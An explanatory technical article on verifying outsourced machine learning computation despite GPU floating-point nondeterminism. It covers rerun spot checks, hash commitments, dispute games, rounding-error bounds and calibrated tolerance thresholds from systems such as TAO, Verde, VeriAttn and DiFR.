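# Tolerance-Based Dispute Resolution for Nondeterministic Machine Learning Computation

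## Why honest reruns differ, and how reruns are used to check outsourced computation

Tolerance-based dispute resolution is a way to check machine learning work done on someone else's computer. A customer sends out a job, such as answering a prompt with a large language model or training a network for a thousand steps. The customer, or someone acting for them, then repeats all or part of the job and compares the results. Requiring an exact match would often reject honest work, because neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) in rounded arithmetic, and two honest runs on different machines rarely agree to the last digit. A tolerance-based scheme therefore accepts any result within a set distance, called the threshold, of the rerun's result, and has a procedure for settling disagreements.

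The provider runs the job, and the checker reruns it and compares the results. If the two parties disagree, a referee decides. The referee may be a committee, a trusted machine or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). A check can reject an honest result (a false alarm) or accept a dishonest one (a missed fraud), and moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely.

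Instead of relying on reruns, a provider can attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program, but these proofs take a long time to generate. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) puts one such system, zkLLM, at 986 seconds of proving per inference step for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 23 days.

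### What the provider computes, and what it can save

A neural network is a chain of operators, each of which turns arrays of numbers into another array. Examples are matrix multiplication and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of a few thousand numbers. The operators then transform these lists layer by layer, and the numbers at the intermediate layers are called activations. The model finally outputs one score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the token with the highest logit; otherwise it draws one at random, favouring high scores. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

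Most of the arithmetic multiplies activations by the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Seventy billion weights take up 280 gigabytes in FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, 140 in the 16-bit format BF16, and 35 in 4 bits. Storing or computing a model's numbers in fewer bits is called quantization. It saves time as well as memory, because the GPU must read the weights again at every step of generation. The speed of that reading limits the speed of generation, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

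A provider paid to run the full model has an incentive to run something cheaper. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, list smaller models, lower precision and stopping before the last layer among the possible downgrades. Ong and colleagues add pruned weights and compressed caches. The customer sees only the output text, which still reads well when the model is slightly degraded.

Quality varies between providers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' tool-calling behaviour was only 61–72% similar to a reference implementation. Low similarity doesn't prove cheating, because a bug can also change a model's output. The same paper describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. A checker usually can't infer a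 provider's motive from the numbers, and many customers care less about the motive than about not getting what they ordered.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

A floating-point number works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. It has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits. BF16 has the same range but only 7 mantissa bits, and the FP8 layout studied in *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh, et al., 2026) has 3.

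With a fixed number of digits, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so it can hold only 128 values from 256 up to 512, spaced 2 apart. If 256, 1 and 1 are added from left to right, rounding to BF16 after each addition with ties going to even, the result is 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258.

- Starting from the left, 256 + 1 is 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic breaks ties in favour of the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, and that is 256. Adding the other 1 loses it in the same way. The total is 256.
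- Starting from the right, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Both steps are exact.

So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The grouping changes the answer even though each addition follows the standard, because floating-point addition is not associative.

The effect in this example is weaker on real GPUs. The tensor cores on NVIDIA chips, which multiply small blocks of matrices in one instruction, take BF16 inputs but keep the running total in FP32, where the gap between adjacent values just above 256 is about 0.00003. This extra precision is lost when the software stores the total in BF16 for the next operator. Totals of 256.99997 and 257.00003, which are nearly equal, then round to 256 and 258.

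Adding even a few numbers in a different order can change the computed result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

### Where the different orders come from

One entry of a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, which a GPU divides among its cores before combining the partial sums. The GPU program that does this for a given operator is called a kernel, and each kernel groups the terms in its own way. Anything that changes the kernel or how it divides the work can change the last bits of the result.

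Using different types of GPU is the most obvious reason honest reruns differ. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which is exactly 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. Their tests found that the tensor cores of the two chip generations share the same structure, so it is hard to say whether the hardware or the software caused this difference.

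The same code can run different kernels on different GPUs because NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks a kernel according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. Cooper and colleagues ran identical inputs in seven matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, computing in FP32. No shape gave bitwise identical results on all three. When two GPUs' results differed, 88–99% of the output numbers were different, by at most a few millionths of the output's scale. Some pairs gave identical results on some shapes, apparently because cuBLAS chose the same kernel for both.

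Batch size matters because servers process several customers' requests together. When there are many rows to compute, each core can take whole sums, but when there are few, the library splits each sum across several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then adds the parts. One customer's result therefore depends on how many other customers are connected. Thinking Machines showed this by multiplying one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048. The two answers differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs were harsh, with products of up to a million that largely cancel, but mathematically the answers should have been identical.

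Large models also use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold part of a matrix and the system combines their results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that token probabilities tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two.

Software versions can also make reruns differ. PyTorch, a library used to write many neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms, according to its *Reproducibility* page (2018, updated in 2026). *Vosti* (2026) lists other choices within a single server that change matrix shapes while a request is running, including splitting a long prompt into chunks and evicting or recomputing cached results.

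Thinking Machines' account fits the evidence better than a popular explanation that leaves all this out and blames thread races, in which GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. Yuan and colleagues give thread scheduling this role. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU, every result matched to the bit. They add that generating text with a language model normally involves none of the operations in which such races occur, though a common implementation of one training operation does. Their account also means that much of the variation is repeatable in principle. A checker who knew the provider's chip, software and batch at every moment could often reproduce the bits, but those conditions change with the server's load, and the provider may keep no record of them. Some kernels add in the same order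 whatever the load, but they run more slowly.

Some mismatches come from differences in the input rather than the arithmetic, so a rerun is a valid check only if both sides use byte-identical input. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs straddled midnight, the two sides received slightly different prompts, and outputs diverged between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence.

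### Eighty answers to one prompt

These differences in the last bits can change the generated text. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens per answer. It used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, yet the runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, when giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each token is computed from the text before it, so one different token can change everything after it.

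If no answer accounts for more than 78 runs in 1,000, two runs picked at random will agree at most 7.8% of the time. By this rough estimate, a checker who regenerated the answer under the same conditions and required identical text would reject an honest provider more than nine times in ten.

Reruns diverge most easily where the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other. They also ran several models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, and few commercial providers will accept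 that.

### Checking a finished text is faster than writing it

The checker doesn't have to generate the answer again. Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, with a pass through every layer for each token. It keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Decoding is slow because the GPU spends most of its time reading weights and cached values from memory and does little arithmetic with them each time.

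A checker who already has the answer can skip decoding. The logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, which are all known. So the checker feeds the prompt and answer through the model together, as if the whole text were a prompt, and gets the activations and logits for every position in one prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at 3–5 times that of decoding.

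Feeding in the provider's own tokens also lets the checker keep comparing positions even where regenerated text would have diverged. In the Feynman experiment, a checker who regenerated the text might have written "Queens" at token 103 where the provider wrote "New York City", and nothing after that point would have been comparable. A checker who follows the provider's text sees a close call at that token and can continue the comparison.

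Checking with prefill adds another source of rounding differences, because the provider produced the output by decoding. Thinking Machines give an example from attention, the operator that combines information from earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel adds terms in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it uses three blocks for the first group and two for the second, five in all. A single pass over the same 128 tokens uses four. Because the same terms are grouped differently, the last bits of the result can differ even on the same GPU.

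### Spot checks

Rerunning every job would double the bill or, at best, increase it by a fraction. A spot check reruns only a random sample of jobs. The provider must not know in advance which jobs will be rerun, or it could do those properly and cheat on the rest.

If a provider cheats on a fraction *f* of its jobs and a checker reruns *n* jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one bad job is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming each rerun shows for certain whether the provider cheated. For a provider who cheats on one job in ten, 22 reruns give a 90% chance of detection and 44 give 99%. For one who cheats on one job in a hundred, a 90% chance takes about 230 reruns. The number of reruns needed depends on the fraction of jobs the provider cheats on and hardly at all on how many jobs it runs. Sampling therefore works well against a provider who has quietly switched every customer to a cheaper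 model, but poorly against one who alters one answer in a million.

The formula assumes that a rerun shows whether the provider did the job honestly, which is not true when honest reruns can differ. If each honest job has a 5% chance of failing the comparison, 44 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one failure about 90% of the time, so a single mismatch does not prove cheating.

### Commitments and the dispute game

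Both kinds of check require the provider to fix its claims before it learns what the checker will look at. The provider does this by publishing a commitment, usually a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same data always give the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. A provider that has published the hash of its activations therefore can't later substitute others that suit it better. The hash also takes up far less space than the activations. Ong and colleagues calculate that storing only the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.7 terabytes.

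A Merkle tree extends the idea to many pieces of data. The provider hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the provider to every piece. To show later that a piece was in the tree, the provider reveals it along with one neighbouring hash at each level, which is ten hashes for a tree over 1,024 pieces. Anyone can then recompute the path up to the root and compare the result with the published one.

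Commitments make the dispute game possible. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts to neural networks a protocol that Canetti and colleagues published in 2013 for ordinary programs. If two parties start from the same state and end with different results, there must be some step where they had the same inputs but produced different outputs. The referee only has to find that step and repeat it. For a training job with two providers, the game runs as follows.

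1. Each provider sends the referee a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. Otherwise each sends hashes of a series of checkpoints, snapshots of the model's state during training. The referee finds the last one on which they agree and the first on which they differ. The providers rerun only the stretch between the two with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the parties repeat this until a single training step remains.
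3. For that step, each provider sends a list with one hash per operator. Each hash covers the operator's type and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The lists are the leaves of the Merkle trees whose roots the providers sent as checkpoint hashes, so neither can change its story at this stage.
4. The referee finds the first operator where the lists differ. In the basic case both providers claim the same inputs and different outputs, and the referee reruns that one operator to see who is right.

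During the search, each provider repeats under 6% of the training run with 20 checkpoints per round, or about 1% with 100. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that increase in checkpoints raises storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. If all the providers cheat, the referee can accept a wrong result. In any case, the customer pays for at least two full runs.

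Other designs avoid the second run by default. In Yao and colleagues' system, one provider posts its result with a commitment and a deposit, and the result becomes final unless someone objects within a set period, called the challenge window. A provider who loses the dispute forfeits the deposit. *opML* (2024) narrows the dispute to a single machine instruction, which is small enough for a smart contract to execute. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so thirty rounds are enough to search a billion instructions.

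### One changed bit

At every stage of these games the referee compares hashes, which shows only whether they are the same or different. Cryptographers design hash functions so that the slightest change in the input scrambles the whole output, because otherwise a cheat could adjust the data a little at a time until the hash matched. In BF16, the numbers 256 and 258 differ only in the last bit. If two lists of a million activations are identical except that one contains 256 where the other contains 258, their hashes have no more visible relation than if the lists came from different models.

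This is what a checker wants for ordinary software, but it breaks both methods for neural networks. A spot check that compares hashes of activations will reject almost every honest provider whose GPU differs from the checker's, because most of the numbers differ in their last bits. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service that settles disputes by rerunning jobs, concludes that if even one bit differed, there would be no way to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. Its solution is to make every run identical.

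The problem is worse in a dispute game, because the game looks for the *first* difference. Suppose a provider runs a 32-layer model correctly except for one operator in layer 20, which it replaces with one that takes less compute. The checker runs the whole model correctly on another type of GPU. Their hashes will probably first differ at one of the early matrix multiplications in layer 1, purely because of rounding. The search stops there, so the referee never checks the operator in layer 20.

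The referee then reruns the harmless operator on its own hardware and compares hashes again. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the A100 and the L40S produced different results from identical inputs for all seven matrix shapes. An honest provider with an L40S would lose all seven disputes if the referee used an A100.

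## Error thresholds for a single operator

A referee who compares hashes would rule against an honest provider if one matrix product differed in its last bit. The referee could instead rerun the operator and accept the provider's output if the differences between the two outputs are small. The threshold is easiest to work out for a single operator whose inputs both parties agree on, because then only the arithmetic of that step can differ.

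### Acceptance regions and the two kinds of error

The acceptance region is the set of results that a check treats as correct. In its simplest form it is an interval around each number in the reference output. If the checker's rerun gives 0.70538 for one entry and the threshold is 0.00001, the interval runs from 0.70537 to 0.70539. The provider's output passes if every entry falls inside its interval.

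The threshold determines both the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest results rejected, and the missed-fraud rate, which is the share of dishonest results accepted. Suppose a checker records the largest deviation in each output for many honest runs and for many runs by a provider who uses arithmetic that takes less compute. With invented figures, the results might look like this.

| Threshold | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted |
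|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.000005 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 60% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row cuts false alarms a hundredfold but lets through sixty times as many frauds. Changing the threshold cannot lower both rates. To lower both, the checker has to change the measurement so that honest and dishonest results overlap less, for example by rerunning the job on the provider's type of GPU.

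Error rates that look negligible for one operator add up over a whole model. The models in the TAO experiments have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. If each of 5,000 operators had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding its threshold in an honest run, about 39% of honest runs would contain at least one violation.

False alarms also make penalties less effective at deterring fraud. In the system that Yao and colleagues propose, a provider who loses a dispute pays a fine out of its deposit. Running a job honestly costs C, and the cheaper computation a cheat would substitute costs C′. The missed-fraud rate is ε₁, and an honest job draws a fine with probability ε₂. A cheat is caught with probability *d*, which is the chance that anybody checks the job multiplied by 1 − ε₁. Honesty then pays better than cheating only if the fine exceeds (C − C′) / (*d* − ε₂).

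If a verifier checks 10% of jobs and misses 20% of the frauds among them, *d*, the chance that a fraud is caught, is 8%. Without false alarms, the fine must be more than 12.5 times what the provider saves by cheating. If 5% of honest jobs are fined, it must be more than 33 times the saving. If 8% are fined, no fine deters cheating, because raising it adds the same expected cost to honest and fraudulent jobs.

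### Worst-case rounding bounds

A threshold can be either derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic or set by measuring how much honest machines differ. Yao and colleagues do both in TAO, which they first published in October 2025 under the name NAO and revised in March 2026.

The derivation starts from the standard model of floating-point arithmetic. When a computer adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers, it returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is an unknown error no larger than *u* in size. The constant *u*, called the unit roundoff, depends only on the number format. It is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, for FP32, and 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039, for BF16. For example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in BF16, an error of 1 part in 257, or about 0.00389, which is just under the limit. The model assumes that the computer rounds to the nearest available number and that no value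 is too large or too close to zero for the format.

Now add three numbers from left to right. The first addition gives (x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁). The second gives ((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂). Multiplied out, x₁ and x₂ each carry two error factors and x₃ carries one. In a sum of *n* terms there are *n* − 1 additions, so no term can carry more than *n* − 1 factors, whatever the order. A product of *k* such factors differs from 1 by at most γₖ = *ku* / (1 − *ku*), which gives the deterministic bound:

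|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ₋₁ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The bound covers every grouping of the terms, so it applies to any GPU that really adds them all up in the stated precision.

For a sum of 4,096 terms in FP32, *k* is 4,095 and the factor γ is about 0.00024. If the terms are all positive and close to 1, the total is about 4,096 and the error bound is about 1. FP32 represents numbers around 4,096 in steps of about 0.0005, so the bound covers about 2,000 representable values on each side of the total. The bound is even looser relative to the total when positive and negative terms cancel. If the same terms have random signs, the total is typically around 64 in magnitude, but the bound is still about 1 because it depends on the terms' absolute values.

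An error that large requires every rounding to go in the worst direction. Rounding errors usually go both ways and partly cancel, much as the steps of a random walk do. If they are independent and average zero, the total error grows with the square root of the number of additions. The probabilistic bound replaces γₖ with

γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√*k* *u* + *ku*² / (1 − *u*)) − 1, which is close to λ√*k* *u*

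and holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)² / 2). The parameter λ sets the confidence. Yao and colleagues use λ = 4, which gives at least 99.93%.

For the sum of 4,096 FP32 terms, the probabilistic factor is about 0.000015, a sixteenth of the deterministic factor, and the permitted error falls from 1 to about 0.06. The advantage grows with length, because making the sum 16 times as long multiplies the deterministic factor by 16 and the probabilistic factor by 4.

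The 99.93% guarantee is conditional and applies to one sum, but a matrix product contains one sum per entry. For an output with a million entries, the bound allows up to 670 honest entries to fall outside their intervals. Raising λ to 6.6 reduces the chance that any of a million honest entries falls outside to below 0.1%, and makes the intervals only 1.65 times as wide.

Independence of rounding errors is harder to guarantee. When 4,096 ones are added in BF16 from left to right, the total stops growing at 256, and every rounding error is in the same direction. The probabilistic factor for a BF16 sum of this length is about 1.9, so the bound covers this wrong total, but it would also cover a total of zero. The deterministic formula stops working at 256 additions because *ku* reaches 1. GPUs avoid the worst of these errors by keeping running totals in FP32, and the TAO experiments run whole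 models in FP32.

The 99.93% probability refers to rounding errors drawn at random, but a given kernel on a given input usually makes the same errors every time. An unlucky provider will therefore usually fail again on the next attempt. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which derives acceptance regions for testing GPU kernels, likewise defines its false-alarm rate over executions of the mathematical model, not over repeated runs on a GPU.

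### The bound for softmax, line by line

Most operators take several steps, and each step carries over error from the one before and adds its own rounding error. The error carried over is at most the sum of each input's error times the absolute value of the derivative with respect to that input. The added rounding error is at most *u* times the absolute value of the result. Higher-order terms such as *u*² are small enough to ignore.

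Softmax shows how this works. Take three scores, 12, 11 and 9, in FP32, and write ε for the error bound on each quantity.

1. Find the largest score, *m* = 12. Comparing numbers involves no rounding.
2. Subtract it from every score: *z* = *x* − *m*, which gives 0, −1 and −3. The bound is ε_z ≤ *u*(|*x*| + |*m*|), so 24*u*, 23*u* and 21*u*.
3. Take exponentials: *e* = exp(*z*), which gives 1, 0.368 and 0.050. The derivative of the exponential is the exponential itself, so the inherited part is |*e*|ε_z. The GPU's exponential function adds up to 2*u*|*e*|. The totals are 26*u*, 9.2*u* and 1.1*u*.
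4. Add the exponentials: *S* = 1.418. The bound is ε_S ≤ γ̃ Σ|*e*| + (1 + γ̃) Σε_e. The first part is about 8*u*, from rounding in the sum, and the second about 36.3*u*, from the errors already in the exponentials. Together they make 44.4*u*.
5. Divide: the first probability is *y* = 1 / 1.418 = 0.705. The bound is ε_y ≤ ε_e / *S* + *e*ε_S / *S*² + *u*|*y*|, which comes to 18.3*u* + 22.1*u* + 0.7*u*, or 41.1*u*.

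In FP32, 41.1*u* is about 0.0000025, so the acceptance region for the top probability is 0.705 plus or minus that amount.

More than half of this bound comes from step 2, where it is loose. The rounding error in a subtraction is at most *u* times the size of the difference, and here the computer calculates 12 − 11 exactly. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 11 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the same derivation then gives 10.2*u*, about a quarter of the earlier bound.

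Yao and colleagues wrote derivations like this for softmax and 35 other common operators. Their software computes the bounds from the actual inputs during the run, using 64-bit arithmetic. Operators that only move data add no error. For functions such as the exponential, the software uses the maximum error that NVIDIA publishes. It does not carry bounds from one operator to the next, which Yao and colleagues consider impractical for deep networks.

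### Measured error profiles

To measure how much honest runs differ, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100), which makes six pairs. For each operator, input and pair, they subtracted one GPU's output from the other's, element by element. They recorded each difference in absolute terms and relative to the size of the value.

An operator's output can have millions of elements, and its shape changes with the length of the prompt, so a separate threshold for each element would not carry over to the next prompt. The thresholds instead apply to percentiles of the errors. The 50th percentile is the error that half the elements stay below, and the 100th is the largest error. Calibration covered 23 percentiles of the absolute errors and 23 of the relative errors. Each threshold is the maximum value of its percentile over all device pairs and all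 50 calibration inputs, multiplied by 3 as a safety margin. The provider commits to the thresholds along with the model, so neither party can change them once a dispute has begun.

Suppose the largest calibrated values for an operator are 1 millionth at the 50th percentile, 5 millionths at the 99th and 20 millionths at the 100th. If the thresholds are three times these values, an output passes only if at least half its elements are within 3 millionths of the reference, 99% are within 15 and all are within 60. A check on the maximum alone would let a provider shift every element by 60 millionths. The profile prevents this, but it does not restrict where the few large errors fall, so a provider could choose their positions to try to change the answer.

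Two GPUs that disagree on a matrix product can still match exactly on a small share of its elements, as they did in Cooper and colleagues' tests. The calibrated error at the 1st percentile can therefore be zero, and tripling it still gives a threshold of zero. A new GPU that matched on slightly fewer elements would then fail at that percentile, unless the check sets a minimum threshold.

The procedure may also make the thresholds looser than a test of one operator requires. As Yao and colleagues describe it, each GPU runs the whole model on the same starting input. By the 500th operator, the two GPUs are working from slightly different numbers, so the recorded difference includes drift from the first 499. Including that drift suits a comparison of two complete runs, but there is no earlier drift to allow for when both parties have agreed on an operator's inputs.

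#### How stable the profiles are

Because fifty inputs is a small sample, Yao and colleagues tested whether the profiles had stabilized by the end of calibration. For each operator, they tracked the median error at a given percentile as inputs accumulated and computed four statistics, all relative to the size of the error.

- Drift: the largest gap between the final median and the running median at any of the last ten steps.
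- Influence: the largest change in the median from dropping any single input.
- Late adjustment: the largest single-step change in the running median over the last ten steps.
- Local variability: the standard deviation of medians taken over sliding windows of ten inputs.

The reported results cover Qwen3-8B (a language model), BERT-large (an older model that classifies text) and ResNet-152 (an image classifier), at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. For the typical operator, drift, influence and late adjustment are about zero. For nine operators in ten, drift is at most 5%, influence at most 2%, late adjustment at most 3% and local variability at most 11%.

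These figures are reassuring about the middle of the error distribution, but false alarms depend on its extremes. The figures track the median over inputs, which stabilizes much faster as inputs are added than the maximum used to set the thresholds. If the next input resembles the 50 in the calibration set, the chance that its error at a given percentile exceeds all of theirs is 1 in 51, or about 2%. With dozens of percentiles per operator and thousands of operators, at least one such excess is almost certain in any new run, and the factor of 3 has to be large enough to cover it.

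Yao and colleagues ran the full check on 1,000 honest inputs per model and got no false alarms, whether they used the calibrated maxima as thresholds or doubled or tripled them. Loosening a threshold cannot add false alarms, so the result with the original maxima is the most informative. Zero false alarms in 1,000 inputs implies, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 0.3%. A service that checked a million honest jobs could still wrongly flag up to about 3,000 of them.

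#### How much tighter than the rounding bounds

On the two transformers, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the rounding bounds. In BERT-large, 80% of operators had errors of at most 0.000001, while the most common rounding bound was around 0.001. In Qwen3-8B, the errors were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and the bounds were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to cancellation between positive and negative terms, which the bounds do not account for.

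ResNet-152 doesn't show this gap. Its measured errors and its bounds both cluster around 0.00001, although the bounds have a longer tail of large values. Each bound limits the distance between one run and the exact answer, so two honest runs that err in opposite directions can differ by up to two bounds. TAO's rounding check allows a difference of only one bound between the provider's output and a reference run in FP32. On the transformers, honest errors are so far inside the bounds that this hardly matters. ResNet-152 has less room, and a strict guarantee would need an interval twice as wide.

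A threshold hundreds of times larger than any honest error also leaves room for deliberate changes. On Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues' simulated attackers sometimes changed the next token while staying within the rounding bounds, but never while staying within the measured profiles. TAO therefore uses the bounds to reject gross deviations and leaves closer cases to a committee that applies the profiles. Unlike the profiles, the bounds need no calibration, and anyone can recompute them from the inputs without trusting another party's measurements.

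### Simpler tolerance rules

Most software tests use a much cruder threshold, accepting a difference of up to atol + rtol × |reference|, where atol is a fixed absolute tolerance and rtol a fixed relative one. Programmers usually choose both by hand, and *Beyond atol and rtol* gives examples of very loose choices. One test in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, set both to 0.5, which would accept a result of 2 where the reference was 1. A BF16 test in Liger-Kernel, a library of hand-written GPU kernels, sets atol to 10,000.

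Tolerances can also be too strict. *Beyond atol and rtol* applied PyTorch's default tolerances to Liger kernels and found that they flagged 24% of correct runs, often because the low-precision reference was less accurate than the kernel. The same problem can arise in disputes over outsourced computation. If a provider computes more precisely than the checker, its result will differ from the checker's rerun, and a symmetric threshold penalises the difference whichever side caused it.

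One problem with a fixed tolerance is that it ignores the input. The deterministic bound for 4,096 FP32 terms is about 1 when the terms are close to 1, and about 0.001 when they are close to 0.001. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 is a hundred times stricter than the bound in the first case and ten times looser in the second. *Beyond atol and rtol* therefore computes a separate acceptance region for each input, using a description of the calculation that specifies the precision of each step. The region covers every result that a permitted implementation could produce. Which results count as correct thus depends on the list of permitted implementations, and the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the hardware and the kernel satisfy the list's assumptions.

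An intermediate approach is to calibrate a tolerance for each combination of operator and number format from runs of correct code. This catches smaller faults than a hand-picked tolerance does, but its false alarm rate depends on how well the calibration runs represent later ones.

#### Twice the largest clean residual

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that uses one error threshold per check. An untrusted GPU computes attention, and a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the main processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with, checks the results. Recomputing everything there would be slow, so VeriAttn uses a random projection. To check that a matrix C equals A × B, the trusted environment draws a secret vector *w* of random numbers from a normal distribution, then calculates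 A(B*w*) and C*w* and compares them. Multiplying matrices by a vector takes far less work than multiplying them by each other. On a 6,000-token prompt with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, this check took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for recomputation.

If C is correct, the two vectors differ only by rounding. The largest entry of the difference is the residual, and the check passes if it is at most a tolerance ε. If C is wrong, let σ be the size of the error in its worst row, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The probability that the wrong result passes is at most

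2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance gets through at most 8% of the time, and an error equal to the tolerance up to 68% of the time. Repeating the check with independent vectors multiplies these probabilities together. After ten repetitions, the limit is about 2% for an error equal to the tolerance but still 63% for one half as large. So the tolerance doesn't act as a sharp cut-off. Raising it increases missed fraud smoothly, and the formula shows by how much.

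The projection works only for linear operations, and softmax contains exponentials. To check these, VeriAttn uses the identity exp(s₁)^a₁ × exp(s₂)^a₂ = exp(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂). The trusted side picks a secret whole number for each score, raises each exponential from the GPU to the matching power, multiplies the results together and takes the logarithm. This should equal the weighted sum of the scores, up to a second tolerance. If the GPU altered two or more entries of the same row, the chance that the errors cancel exactly is at most one over the number of possible values for each secret number.

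To set the tolerances, Chen and colleagues ran honest GPU computations in FP16, a 16-bit format, computed the residuals in FP32 on the trusted side, and doubled the largest residual. They then ran 1,000 honest trials and 1,000 with injected faults for each check, covering both operations in both prefill and decoding. The system rejected no honest run and caught every fault.

For honest runs, that result resembles TAO's, with a false-alarm rate below about 0.3% per check, but all the runs came from a single H20 GPU, so they are little evidence of the rate for a provider with different hardware. The faults were too large to test the tolerance well. Each altered number moved by at least 0.01, or by 1% if it was greater than 1, while a single FP16 rounding is off by at most 0.05%. The experiment included no frauds designed to fall near the tolerance, which are the most likely to pass.

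### Which differences count as honest

Calibration by measurement requires deciding which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues faced this choice and treat verification as a hypothesis test. They start by assuming that the provider followed an agreed specification, covering the weights, the precision and the sampling settings, and that only harmless numerical noise separates its results from the checker's. The checker rejects this assumption if a deviation score is higher than nearly all the scores from honest runs. Unlike with a threshold set at a maximum multiplied by a safety factor, they can fix the false-alarm rate in advance, at 1% in their main results, and then measure how many frauds the check catches at that rate.

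The reference setup ran vLLM on one H200 GPU in BF16. Other runs were algebraically equivalent but used A100 GPUs, four GPUs instead of one, or HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM. All of these counted as correct but noisy. They were compared with two kinds of lower-precision runs, one with the KV cache in FP8 and one with 4-bit weights. The table gives the Token-DiFR score that only 1% of tokens exceeded. This score measures, in logits, how far the provider's token fell short of the one the checker would have picked.

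| Setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (reference) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| vLLM, four H200s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM, four A100s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| HuggingFace, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| FP8 cache | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the choice of threshold hardly matters, since every honest setup deviates far less than both cheaper ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the HuggingFace run deviates more than the run with 4-bit weights, although it uses the right weights at the right precision. This is probably partly because the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token goes to, and this changes the activations abruptly.

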